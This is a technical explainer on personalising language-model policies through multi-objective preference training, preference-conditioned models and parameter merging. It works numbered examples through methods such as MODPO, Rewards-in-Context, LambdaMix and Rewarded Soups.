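# Personalising a language model's policy: merging specialised models, conditioning on preferences, and steering at inference time

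## The objective of personalisation and a worked example

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt. Viewed as a rule for responding, the model is called a policy and written π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Pre-training on large bodies of text produces a policy that continues text, and preference training then shifts it towards responses that people like. But people like different things. When users ask for an explanation of a technical concept, some want a concise definition and others want a long explanation with examples. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) treats these as legitimate differences between people rather than disagreements about quality.

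Personalising the policy means giving each user, or each group of users, response probabilities that suit them. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the goal as finding, for each user u, the policy with the highest expected r(x,y,u), where r(x,y,u) measures how well response y to prompt x satisfies u. The policies can be separate models, models that share most of their parameters, or a single model that receives different information about each user. A single user rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so developers often work with groups of users who share preferences.

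### Preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good example answers. The result normally serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which later training should not stray too far. People then compare pairs of its responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score, r(x,y). Under the common Bradley–Terry assumption, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁)+exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores. A response that scores one point higher is therefore preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses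 with a high reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) carries out that last stage by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them with the reward model and shifting probability, in small steps, towards the ones that scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The choice matters for personalisation because it limits which rewards can be used. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that DPO can learn only from preference data, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO accept any reward. For example, PPO can directly use a brevity reward that just counts words, but somebody would have to turn that reward into comparisons before DPO could use it.

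### What pooled preferences produce

Ordinary preference training pools the comparisons of all annotators. Suppose a question has three possible answers, one short, one balanced and one detailed. Readers who want brevity score them 2, 1.5 and 0, and readers who want detail score them 0, 1.5 and 2. If 60 of 100 annotators want brevity and the rest want detail, the average scores are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8, which puts the balanced answer first. But if each annotator picks whichever of two answers they score higher, the short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, and the balanced answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the detailed one. A reward model fitted to these choices ranks the short answer first.

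Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward orders responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. This count depends on which responses people prefer, but not on how much the choice matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot provide that information less often, which benefits the majority a little but hurts the poorer students a great deal.

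Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order agrees with average utility when disagreement behaves like the same kind of noise for every response. In the three-answer case, Bradley–Terry noise in the annotators' choices is enough to put the balanced answer first again. Annotators then choose against their own preference less often when it is strong, so the data reflect some of the intensity. Ignoring intensity is not always bad, since a rule that weighed it fully could let a few people with extreme tastes decide the outcome.

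Every user gets the same ranking, whichever way it falls. Gârbacea writes that it serves a hypothetical "average user" who may match no real person, and that someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The reward model's scores do little to reveal the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement, found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when annotators split as when they agree.

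### The objective and its solution

Preference training does not maximise reward alone. For each prompt x it looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy moves probability to responses that the reference model makes unlikely. The positive number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it was fitted on, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, the penalty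 applies at every token.

The problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model while it generates, writes out the derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, so attach a multiplier ν to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero:

r(x,y) − β·(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + ν = 0.

Rearranged, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals r(x,y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

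π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. Because the objective is strictly concave, no other policy does as well.

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The odds of one response against another change by a factor of exp(reward difference/β), so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Lowering β gives the reward more influence and lets the policy move further from the reference model. Training is still necessary because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. PPO approaches the solution by sampling. DPO avoids Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which makes it cancel.

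### Three responses, two experts and one target

With only three responses, Z(x) is easy to compute. Let the reference model give the short, balanced and detailed answers probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and let β = 1. An expert is a policy fine-tuned for a single reward. For the brevity expert, we multiply the reference probabilities by e² ≈ 7.389, e^1.5 ≈ 4.482 and 1, which gives 2.956, 0.896 and 0.400, and divide each by their sum, 4.252. The detail expert has the same probabilities, with those of the short and detailed answers swapped.

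| Response | Reference model | Brevity reward | Detail reward | Brevity expert | Detail expert | Target for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.695 | 0.094 | 0.354 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.292 |
| Detailed | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.695 | 0.354 |

Most users want some of both. The standard way to represent how much they want of each is a vector of preference weights w, non-negative numbers that sum to one. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) write the user's reward as the weighted sum r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K over K separate rewards, and the policy for that user is the solution above with r_w in place of r. This is a strong assumption about people. It does not fit a reader who insists on a minimum of detail and beyond that cares only about length. For a user with weights of one half each, the rewards of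 the three answers become 1, 1.5 and 1, and a method that serves this user perfectly gives the answers the solution's probabilities of about 0.354, 0.292 and 0.354.

The KL penalty keeps the target from always giving the balanced answer, even though this user likes that answer best. A policy that always gave it would earn a reward of 1.5 but incur a KL penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.609, for a net value of −0.109, compared with 1.122 for the target. At β = 0.25, the balanced answer's share would rise to about 0.65. An expert for the wrong preference can be worse than no personalisation, since the brevity expert has a value of 0.846 for the equal-weight user, compared with 1.1 for the untouched reference model.

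The same example shows the problem with aiming at a population average. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the social preference that current training takes as its goal as the average of the personal distributions. For a population split evenly between pure brevity readers and pure detail readers, that average is 0.395, 0.211, 0.395, almost exactly the reference model's distribution. A policy with this distribution fits the population as a whole but neither group, and gives a brevity reader the detailed answer 39% of the time instead of 9%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the more general point that agreement with an aggregate distribution does not guarantee agreement with the groups inside it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

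### The Pareto front and hypervolume

Once there are several rewards, "better" needs a definition. Following Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no available policy dominates, so that any gain on one reward costs something on another. (Strictly, Lu and colleagues reserve "front" for the reward values and call the solutions behind them the Pareto set, but many authors use the one word for both.)

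In the example, the reference model has an expected reward of 1.1 for brevity and 1.1 for detail. The brevity expert has 1.706 and 0.504, the detail expert has the reverse, and the equal-weight target has 1.146 on both. The target dominates the reference model, but no other policy is dominated, so the front among these four consists of the target and the two experts. The front depends on which policies are available. The policy that always gives the balanced answer scores 1.5 on both rewards and would push the target off the front if we ignored the KL penalty. Nobody knows the true front for real language models, so *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), a paper on merging models, defines it relative to a training procedure and compares only policies that the procedure can reach.

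Hypervolume summarises a front as one number. It is measured from a reference point (unrelated to the reference model) that is no better than any of the policies on any reward. With two rewards, each policy covers the rectangle between that point and its own rewards, and the hypervolume is the area of the union of these rectangles. With more than two rewards, it is a volume. If the reference point is (0, 0), the two experts alone have a hypervolume of about 1.467, and adding the target raises it to 1.879. If the reference point is (0.5, 0.5), adding the target raises it from 0.010 to 0.422.

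When the reference point is fixed, a front that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume (*Multi-Objective Optimization with Quantum-Annealing-Inspired Algorithms*, 2026). Hypervolumes measured from different reference points are not comparable, and the choice of point can vary even within a paper. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator for several objectives, uses the base model's scores as the reference point for its main results and early-training scores when it tracks progress during training. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results.

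### Where a preference can enter

The equal-weight user's preference can enter at four places. The most direct is the training objective. Training on the rewards 1, 1.5 and 1 makes the target itself the optimum, but every new set of weights needs a new run. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards have 11 possible weightings and four have 286. A coarser grid is risky because, as Rame and colleagues warn, a small change in preference can change the best policy a lot. Chow and colleagues observe that the user's weights are also usually unknown until the user arrives.

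One can instead train the two experts once, then combine their parameters in proportions that suit the user. Training and storing such experts takes few resources with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The method, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an update, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns and the thin matrices share an inner dimension k, the adapter has k·(n_in + n_out) numbers, while the full matrix has n_in·n_out. With 4,096 rows and columns and k = 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions, the adapter has 65,536 numbers and the full matrix has about 16.8 million. However, the KL formula does not guarantee that adding two experts' parameters will produce 0.354, 0.292, 0.354, because a network's output probabilities are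 not a linear function of its parameters.

A third place to apply the preference is the input. A single model receives the weights, a written instruction, or some answers from the user's group along with the prompt. Changing the preference then requires no retraining, provided the model has learned what the extra input means. Wu and Bodhwani caution that when a model responds to this input, it is easy to assume that it represents the preference faithfully. A demographic label, for instance, may trigger a stereotype instead of the group's actual views.

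Finally, the developer can apply the preference while the model generates, leaving its parameters unchanged. One way is to change the next-token probabilities, either by mixing those of several experts or by favouring continuations with a high estimated reward. Another is to add a direction to the model's internal activations. The developer can then change the preference weights from one response to the next, though most versions need extra computation at every token. The four places can be combined, and a system may well use an adapter and an instruction together.

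Personalising a policy changes the language model's probabilities for a particular person, with or without a separate model of that person's reward. A personalised reward model predicts how the person would score a response, but does not change those probabilities on its own. How much of a person's reward anyone can learn from preference data is a separate question.

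## Training one policy for several objectives

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a policy on a user's weighted reward. The developer obtains one reward model per objective, sums their scores with the weights w (a step called scalarisation), and runs PPO on the sum with the usual KL penalty.

Training a separate policy for each weighting takes a lot of compute because there are many weightings. With three rewards and weights that sum to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 13.8 GPU-hours for one MORLHF policy with two safety objectives. At that rate, 66 policies would take about 911 GPU-hours.

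### The MODPO loss

Zhou and colleagues propose multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which still needs a run for every weighting but replaces reinforcement learning with a loss like DPO's. It uses the solution of the KL objective in reverse. The best policy π for weights w satisfies

w₁r₁(x,y) + … + w_K r_K(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Choose one objective k for which people have compared responses, solve this equation for r_k, and insert the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

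−log σ( (β/w_k)·[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))] − (1/w_k)·Σ_{j≠k} w_j·[r_j(x,y⁺) − r_j(x,y⁻)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a reward difference into a probability of being preferred.

The first square brackets contain DPO's measure of how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor 1/w_k is there because objective k makes up only a share w_k of the total, so the policy should move less for a given difference on that objective. The remaining term, the margin, accounts for the other objectives. If they also favour y⁺, the policy has to raise y⁺ further relative to y⁻ to reach the same loss. If they favour y⁻, it can raise y⁺ less or even lower it. When w_k = 1, the margin disappears and the loss reduces to ordinary DPO.

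For the equal-weight user in the three-answer example, let β be 1, with brevity comparisons as the data and detail as the other reward. The short answer beats the balanced one by 0.5 on brevity, so people who compare only brevity prefer it 62% of the time. But it loses by 1.5 on detail, so the margin is −1.5. The expected loss is lowest when twice the first bracket plus 1.5 equals 0.5, so the bracket is −0.5. Although most of the comparisons favour the short answer, training therefore multiplies its odds against the balanced one by e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, which gives exactly the target policy's odds.

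Only objective k needs comparisons. The other rewards can be any scores, so even the word-counting brevity reward can enter through the margin.

Zhou and colleagues trained each safety policy in 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO, compared with 13.8 with MORLHF. For long answers to questions, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. When two existing reward models stood in for human judgement, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, possibly because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse, which is harmless. All the evaluators were automatic, so the results do not establish that people would notice the difference. Training 66 safety policies with MODPO would still take 264 GPU-hours.

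### What a weighted sum misses

Both methods rely on a weighted sum of rewards, which cannot select every policy on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two rewards. None dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. If the rewards have weights w and 1 − w, the policies' totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either the first or the last total is always at least 5, so no weighting picks the middle policy. In Lu and colleagues' geometric explanation, maximising a weighted sum means moving a straight line (or a plane, with three rewards) outwards until it touches the last available point, and it never touches a point where the front curves inwards.

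Choosing between the two extremes at random averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. A language model already samples its responses, so if its policy could be any probability distribution over them, the attainable averages would form a convex set and the weighted sum would arguably miss nothing of value. But a real network cannot represent every distribution, and Lu and colleagues stress that its rewards depend on its parameters in a non-convex way.

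More importantly, each answer is still extreme. If the rewards are correctness and clarity, the user gets either a correct answer they cannot follow or a clear answer that is wrong. A user who judges every answer by its weaker side values the random choice at 0 and the middle policy at 4. The KL penalty helps only a little. If the three score pairs belong to three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, then with equal weights and β = 1 the trained policy gives the middle response 16% of the time and each extreme 42%.

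Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, also object to the weighted sum, because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. They want hard constraints or a strict order of priority for matters such as safety and legality. Another option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 6 for the middle response and 10 for each extreme, so the rule picks the middle one. This works only if the developer applies the rule to each response. Applied to average scores, it would choose the random mixture, whose largest shortfall is 5.

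Weights can be hard to use even when the front has no dent. On a straight front from (10, 0) to (0, 10), any weight above one half selects one end and any weight below it selects the other. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained nine agents with different weights in a small game where a fisherman can fish or gather wood, and one reward often dominated. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), adds a penalty for the distance between the rewards obtained and the preference weights. The policy then follows the weights more closely, but the penalty assumes that a weight of 0.7 corresponds to a reward of about 0.7, so the method depends on the scale of the rewards.

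### Why one objective falls while the total rises

Training on a weighted sum often improves some objectives and damages others. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain when this happens. Consider a small training step of size η on the total score s. The best such step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs) and rescales, as in the KL solution with the current policy in place of the reference model. To first order in η, the expected value of reward r_m then changes by

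η · E_x[Cov(r_m, s)],

where the covariance runs over the policy's responses to prompt x. An objective improves if the responses with a higher total also tend to score higher on that objective, and it gets worse if they tend to score lower. For a weighted sum, Cov(r_m, s) equals Σ_j w_j·Cov(r_m, r_j), so a large weight on an easy objective can turn a harder one negative.

In the three-answer example, brevity and detail each have a variance of 0.84 under the reference model, and their covariance is −0.76. If brevity has weight w, the covariance of detail with the weighted total is 0.84(1 − w) − 0.76w, which is positive only when w is below 0.525. With equal weights, both rewards rise. With a weight of 0.6 on brevity, the covariances are 0.2 for brevity and −0.12 for detail, so detail falls while the total rises. The user has asked for that trade-off here, but it is a failure when the easier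 objective takes over in a way that no user wants. Because the covariances change along with the policy, an objective can improve early in training and decline later.

Lu and Jiang tested nine scalarisation algorithms, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the gradients (the directions in which each reward would move the parameters). They counted interference when one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, they ran the nine algorithms and their own on three small models, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Results on other tasks were stranger, with summaries shrinking from 44 tokens to about 4 and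 their coverage of the text falling from 0.241 to 0.054.

Reinforcement learning can also be unstable with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when it trained on all three objectives, and it fell 0.06 from its peak rather than 0.14. Most of the decline therefore came from training on the objectives together.

The covariance law explains only some of these declines. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it started, which is consistent with the law. But accuracy on MATH-500 had almost no negative covariances and still fell from its peak, as did the coverage of the summaries. The law describes a single small step, and its errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

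COVER, the controller that Lu and Jiang built on the law, tries to intervene early. At each update it computes the covariance between an objective's reward and the amount by which the update pushes each response up or down. It keeps a moving average c̄_m of this covariance and compares it with a target c*_m:

log w_m ← log w_m + ρ · max(0, c*_m − c̄_m),

where ρ is a step size. The weight rises when the average falls below the target and otherwise stays put. With a target of 0.40 for accuracy on the Qwen2.5 model, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44 and the drop from the peak shrank from 0.15 to 0.10, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. A target of 0.15 had no benefit. At 0.20 and above, the average never reached the target, so the controller simply raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total at 0.40. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse of the summaries.

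This can be acceptable to a developer who wants one generally good model, but it is a problem for personalisation, because the weights are supposed to express what the user wants. If a user asks for equal weights and 74% of the weight goes to accuracy, the resulting policy fits someone with different preferences.

### Reward scales and changing weights

The effect of the weights depends on the scale of each reward. If the brevity reward is doubled, so that the three answers score 4, 3 and 0, equal weights have the same effect as a weight of two thirds on brevity at the old scale, and training reduces detail. Developers therefore often normalise each reward before combining them.

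Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and judges each one against the others. This makes it easy to normalise each reward before applying the weights, by subtracting its group mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, trained models with and without this step. On helpfulness and harmlessness, normalising increased hypervolume for all four models (on Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.848 to 0.874). On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, it helped two models and hurt two, and on a rewriting task it hurt both models tested.

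An example helps explain the mixed results. Suppose that four of eight responses in a group solve a problem, and that seven follow both formatting instructions while the eighth follows only one and scores 0.5 for compliance. Before normalisation, a wrong answer lowers the reward by 1 point and the missed instruction lowers it by 0.5. Afterwards, a wrong answer lowers it by about 1.9 standard deviations and the missed instruction by about 2.8, because compliance hardly varies in this group. Normalisation prevents a reward from dominating because of its scale, but it also makes the effective relative weight of the objectives depend on the group.

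Developers can also adjust the reward during training. In the hypervolume-guided version of dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues multiply the weighted reward by 0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the policy adds to the front found so far. This factor applies equally to all objectives, so it changes how strongly the policy learns but keeps the user's balance between them. They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, using three training algorithms and three weightings. It beat constant weights on accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons. A second version adjusts each objective's weight according to how much learning that objective contributes to overall improvement. It is meant for cases where nobody has stated a preference, so it does not personalise the policy.

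### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

All of these methods produce one policy per weighting. A preference-conditioned policy, which takes the preference as an input, needs only one training run.

SteerLM, an early version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), specifies the desired response by its attributes. Developers first train a model to predict attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, then use it to label existing responses. They then fine-tune the language model to reproduce each response when the prompt contains its labels. Training doesn't involve sampling preferences, because each example already has its own scores. At inference, the user supplies the levels they want, on a scale from 0 to 4 in HelpSteer's version. The original method doesn't check whether the output has those levels, so *HelpSteer2* (2024) adds a stage in which the model generates several responses and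 learns to favour those that match the request. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly gives the model explicit scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) normalises each reward across the dataset, writes the scores of every training response into its prompt and fine-tunes the model on the result. Bad responses are useful too, because they teach the model what a low score looks like. Few responses in the dataset score well on several rewards, so the model then generates more. For this stage, Yang and colleagues request the maximum on every reward but one and a random value on the remaining one, and discard responses that fall below a threshold on all rewards. A person may know that brevity matters more to them than detail without knowing what scores to request, so the method translates preference weights into scores.

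With N rewards, the translation sets the requested score to the maximum for any reward whose weight is at least 1/N. For a smaller weight w_i, it sets the score to the minimum plus a fraction N·w_i of the range between the minimum and maximum. In the three-answer example, a user with a weight of 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on detail would request 1.2 for brevity and 2 for detail. The equal-weight user would request 2 for both, which no available answer achieves. Ideally, the model would respond to this impossible request with the balanced answer, the nearest good compromise, but fine-tuning on the scores does not guarantee it.

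The evidence that Rewards-in-Context saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. Yang and colleagues used 153 GPU-hours for it, compared with 1,477 for five MORLHF policies, and reported a better Pareto front. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison, the two methods were about equal. Rewards-in-Context had hypervolumes of 6.69 and 9.26 on two pairs of objectives, and MORLHF had 6.77 and 9.05. Even this comparison somewhat favours Rewards-in-Context, because it had eleven settings and MORLHF had five, and extra settings can never reduce hypervolume.

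### Supplying a direction or weights

Directional Preference Alignment, from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024), replaces the desired scores with a direction in reward space, a vector that specifies which combination of rewards should increase. Training selects responses that score well along the given direction, and users supply their own direction. Unlike preference weights, a direction can have negative components, so if one of the rewards is for length, a user can request more helpfulness and less text.

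Other methods feed the weights into the network's parameters. *Panacea* (2024) uses a LoRA adapter in which a row of numbers, called singular values, sits between the two thin matrices and scales their columns. Most of these numbers are learned, but a few places hold the user's weights, multiplied by a scaling factor:

W = W₀ + B · diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, c·w₁, …, c·w_K) · A.

Each training iteration samples new reward weights, inserts them here, and trains the model on the rewards combined using those weights. After training, the user's weights go in the same places. Conditional Language Policy applies the idea more generally. The version that *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserts the weights into the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

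Karouzos and Aletras extend this approach with LambdaMix, which has one adapter per objective and multiplies each adapter by the user's weight for that objective. The method resembles merging experts, but the adapters train together on responses generated by the mixture. Training starts with equal weights and gradually samples a wider range. One run of 32,000 responses produces a policy for any weighting, whereas training five separate policies took 160,000.

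### How well the policies follow the weights

Karouzos and Aletras also trained Panacea, MOC and a policy with the weights in its prompt, all with GRPO. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed LambdaMix's average helpfulness by 1.93 and its harmlessness by 1.98. The next most responsive conditioned policy, the one with weights in its prompt, changed by only 0.30 and 0.38. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that chooses between several trained adapters did better.

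They also varied the weights in only one place during training, and in neither:

| Adapter mixture during training | Reward weights during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Varies with it | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Varies | Equal | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Equal | Varies | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Equal | Equal | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

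The policy learns to react only when the same weights determine how it responds and how training scores the response. The table also shows that hypervolume is a poor measure of control. The policy trained on equal weights throughout is better overall, with a larger hypervolume than the one with weights in its prompt (0.776), but it is poorly suited to personalisation because it barely reacts to the user.

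These figures are averages over many prompts, and the score for a single answer can move the other way. When Karouzos and Aletras asked LambdaMix about manipulative marketing and raised the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, the harmlessness score of its answer fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8.

Weights not used in training seem to cause few problems as long as they lie between weights that were. He et al. trained MOC, which receives the weights in its prompt, on eleven weightings of two rewards and tested it on four random sets of new ones. The rewards still followed the weights, with no obvious loss of quality. The training weights included both extremes, so this tested only interpolation. When a model is conditioned on requested scores instead, it has to extrapolate if a request goes beyond the scores in the training data. No setting of the weights can express a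 preference for a quality that was not among the training rewards.

The developer may also want to restrict the settings a user can choose. Yang and colleagues warn that a user could request harmful output, and Karouzos and Aletras warn that a user could do so simply by putting no weight on harmlessness.

Users can instead tell an instruction-following model what they want in ordinary words, which needs no training or access to the model's parameters. It is unclear how much the trained methods improve on this with current models. Karouzos and Aletras include the untrained models in their comparison but do not tell them the user's preference. Their policy with weights in its prompt had to learn what the weights meant, so its weak response to them is evidence against using numerical weights in the prompt, but little evidence about written requests.

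Comparisons of input formats also need to use the same training data for each format. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes copies of one model on the same 361,018 conversations, with either a written instruction or a list of attribute levels in the prompt. Prompted-MORL, a baseline in research on merging, also trains one policy on written preferences.

Written preferences are probably better for naming the qualities a user wants than for specifying how much of one to trade for another. "Be brief but include an example" is a clear request, but a model without special training can't be expected to distinguish a brevity weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7. To combine written preferences with numerical weights, He and colleagues suggest a small module that translates the user's words into weights for a conditioned policy. The user could then use ordinary language, but the module would have to estimate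 weights the user hadn't specified.

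## Merging policies trained for single preferences

With merging, the developer applies the user's preference directly to the parameters after training, so the model does not need the extra input that a preference-conditioned policy must learn to use during training.

### The procedure

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, comes down to five steps.

1. Choose one starting model for all the experts, normally a model that already follows instructions.
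2. Train a copy of it on each reward separately, with the usual KL penalty. K rewards give K experts with parameters θ₁, …, θ_K.
3. Choose the merge coefficients λ₁, …, λ_K, non-negative numbers that sum to one. The simplest choice is the user's preference weights. Alternatively, try several settings on sample prompts and keep the one that scores highest on the user's reward.
4. Multiply each expert's parameters by its coefficient and add the results: λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K.
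5. Generate text with the resulting model.

If a parameter is 0.20 in the brevity expert and 0.10 in the detail expert, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 make it 0.17 in the merged model. When the experts are LoRA adapters on the same frozen matrix W₀, the merged layer is W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_K B_K A_K. The developer has to average the products BₖAₖ, because averaging the B and A matrices separately gives a different result. With two experts and equal coefficients, averaging them separately would shrink each expert's own update to a quarter and add the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which combine matrices that were not trained together.

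The merged model is as large as a single expert, so generating text takes the same compute however many experts were merged. Training also takes much less compute than it would with a separate policy for each weighting. If each policy needs the GPU-hours Zhou and colleagues report for MORLHF, training three experts would take about 41 GPU-hours, compared with 911 for a policy at every weighting in steps of 0.1. The experts can also be merged at weightings between those steps. Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches with two rewards, averaging the reward over all possible users, and found that multi-objective training needed many more than two runs to match two merged experts.

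Trying out coefficients also takes computation, but only to generate and score text. Testing 66 settings on 100 prompts each requires 6,600 responses. The experts can be trained on separate machines that never communicate, or even in separate organisations, provided they all start from the same model. Each setting of λ produces a different model, so a company with many users has to merge on demand, store many merged copies, or offer only a few settings.

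### Linear mode connectivity

It is not obvious that a weighted sum of two networks should produce sensible text at all. Rame and colleagues therefore state the property they rely on as a working hypothesis. If R_k(θ) is the expected reward k of the model with parameters θ, then for every reward k and every choice of λ,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_K R_k(θ_K).

They call this hypothesis linear mode connectivity. The right-hand side is the average reward from picking an expert at random for each response, with probabilities λ. Under this hypothesis, merging the experts therefore does at least as well on every reward as switching between them at random.

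In the three-answer example, a uniform merge satisfies the hypothesis if it earns at least 1.105 on both rewards, the average of the experts' 1.706 and 0.504. The target policy for equal weights earns 1.146, so a merge can satisfy the hypothesis and still fall short of the target.

The term has a weaker meaning in most research on merging. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) requires only that the loss on the straight line between two models never rises noticeably above the loss of the worse one. If the same condition were applied to rewards, a uniform merge that scored 0.504 on both brevity and detail would pass, even though it would be useless for personalisation.

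Merging works perfectly when the model's only parameters are three scores, one per answer, and its probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, rescaled to sum to one. Training the brevity expert adds 2, 1.5 and 0 to the reference model's scores, and training the detail expert adds 0, 1.5 and 2. Averaging the two sets of parameters adds 1, 1.5 and 1, which are the equal-weight user's rewards. The merged probabilities are 0.354, 0.292 and 0.354, which match the target.

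A real network's scores are not linear in its parameters, but they are nearly linear over short distances. Rame and colleagues show that the output of a merge of two experts differs from the weighted average of the experts' outputs by an amount of order ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², the squared distance between their parameters. Song and Zheng give a related bound on the loss ℒ of a uniform merge:

ℒ((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − (ℒ(θ₁) + ℒ(θ₂))/2 ≤ (S/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

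where S limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the experts are twice as far apart, the bound allows four times as much damage.

### Why the experts need a shared start

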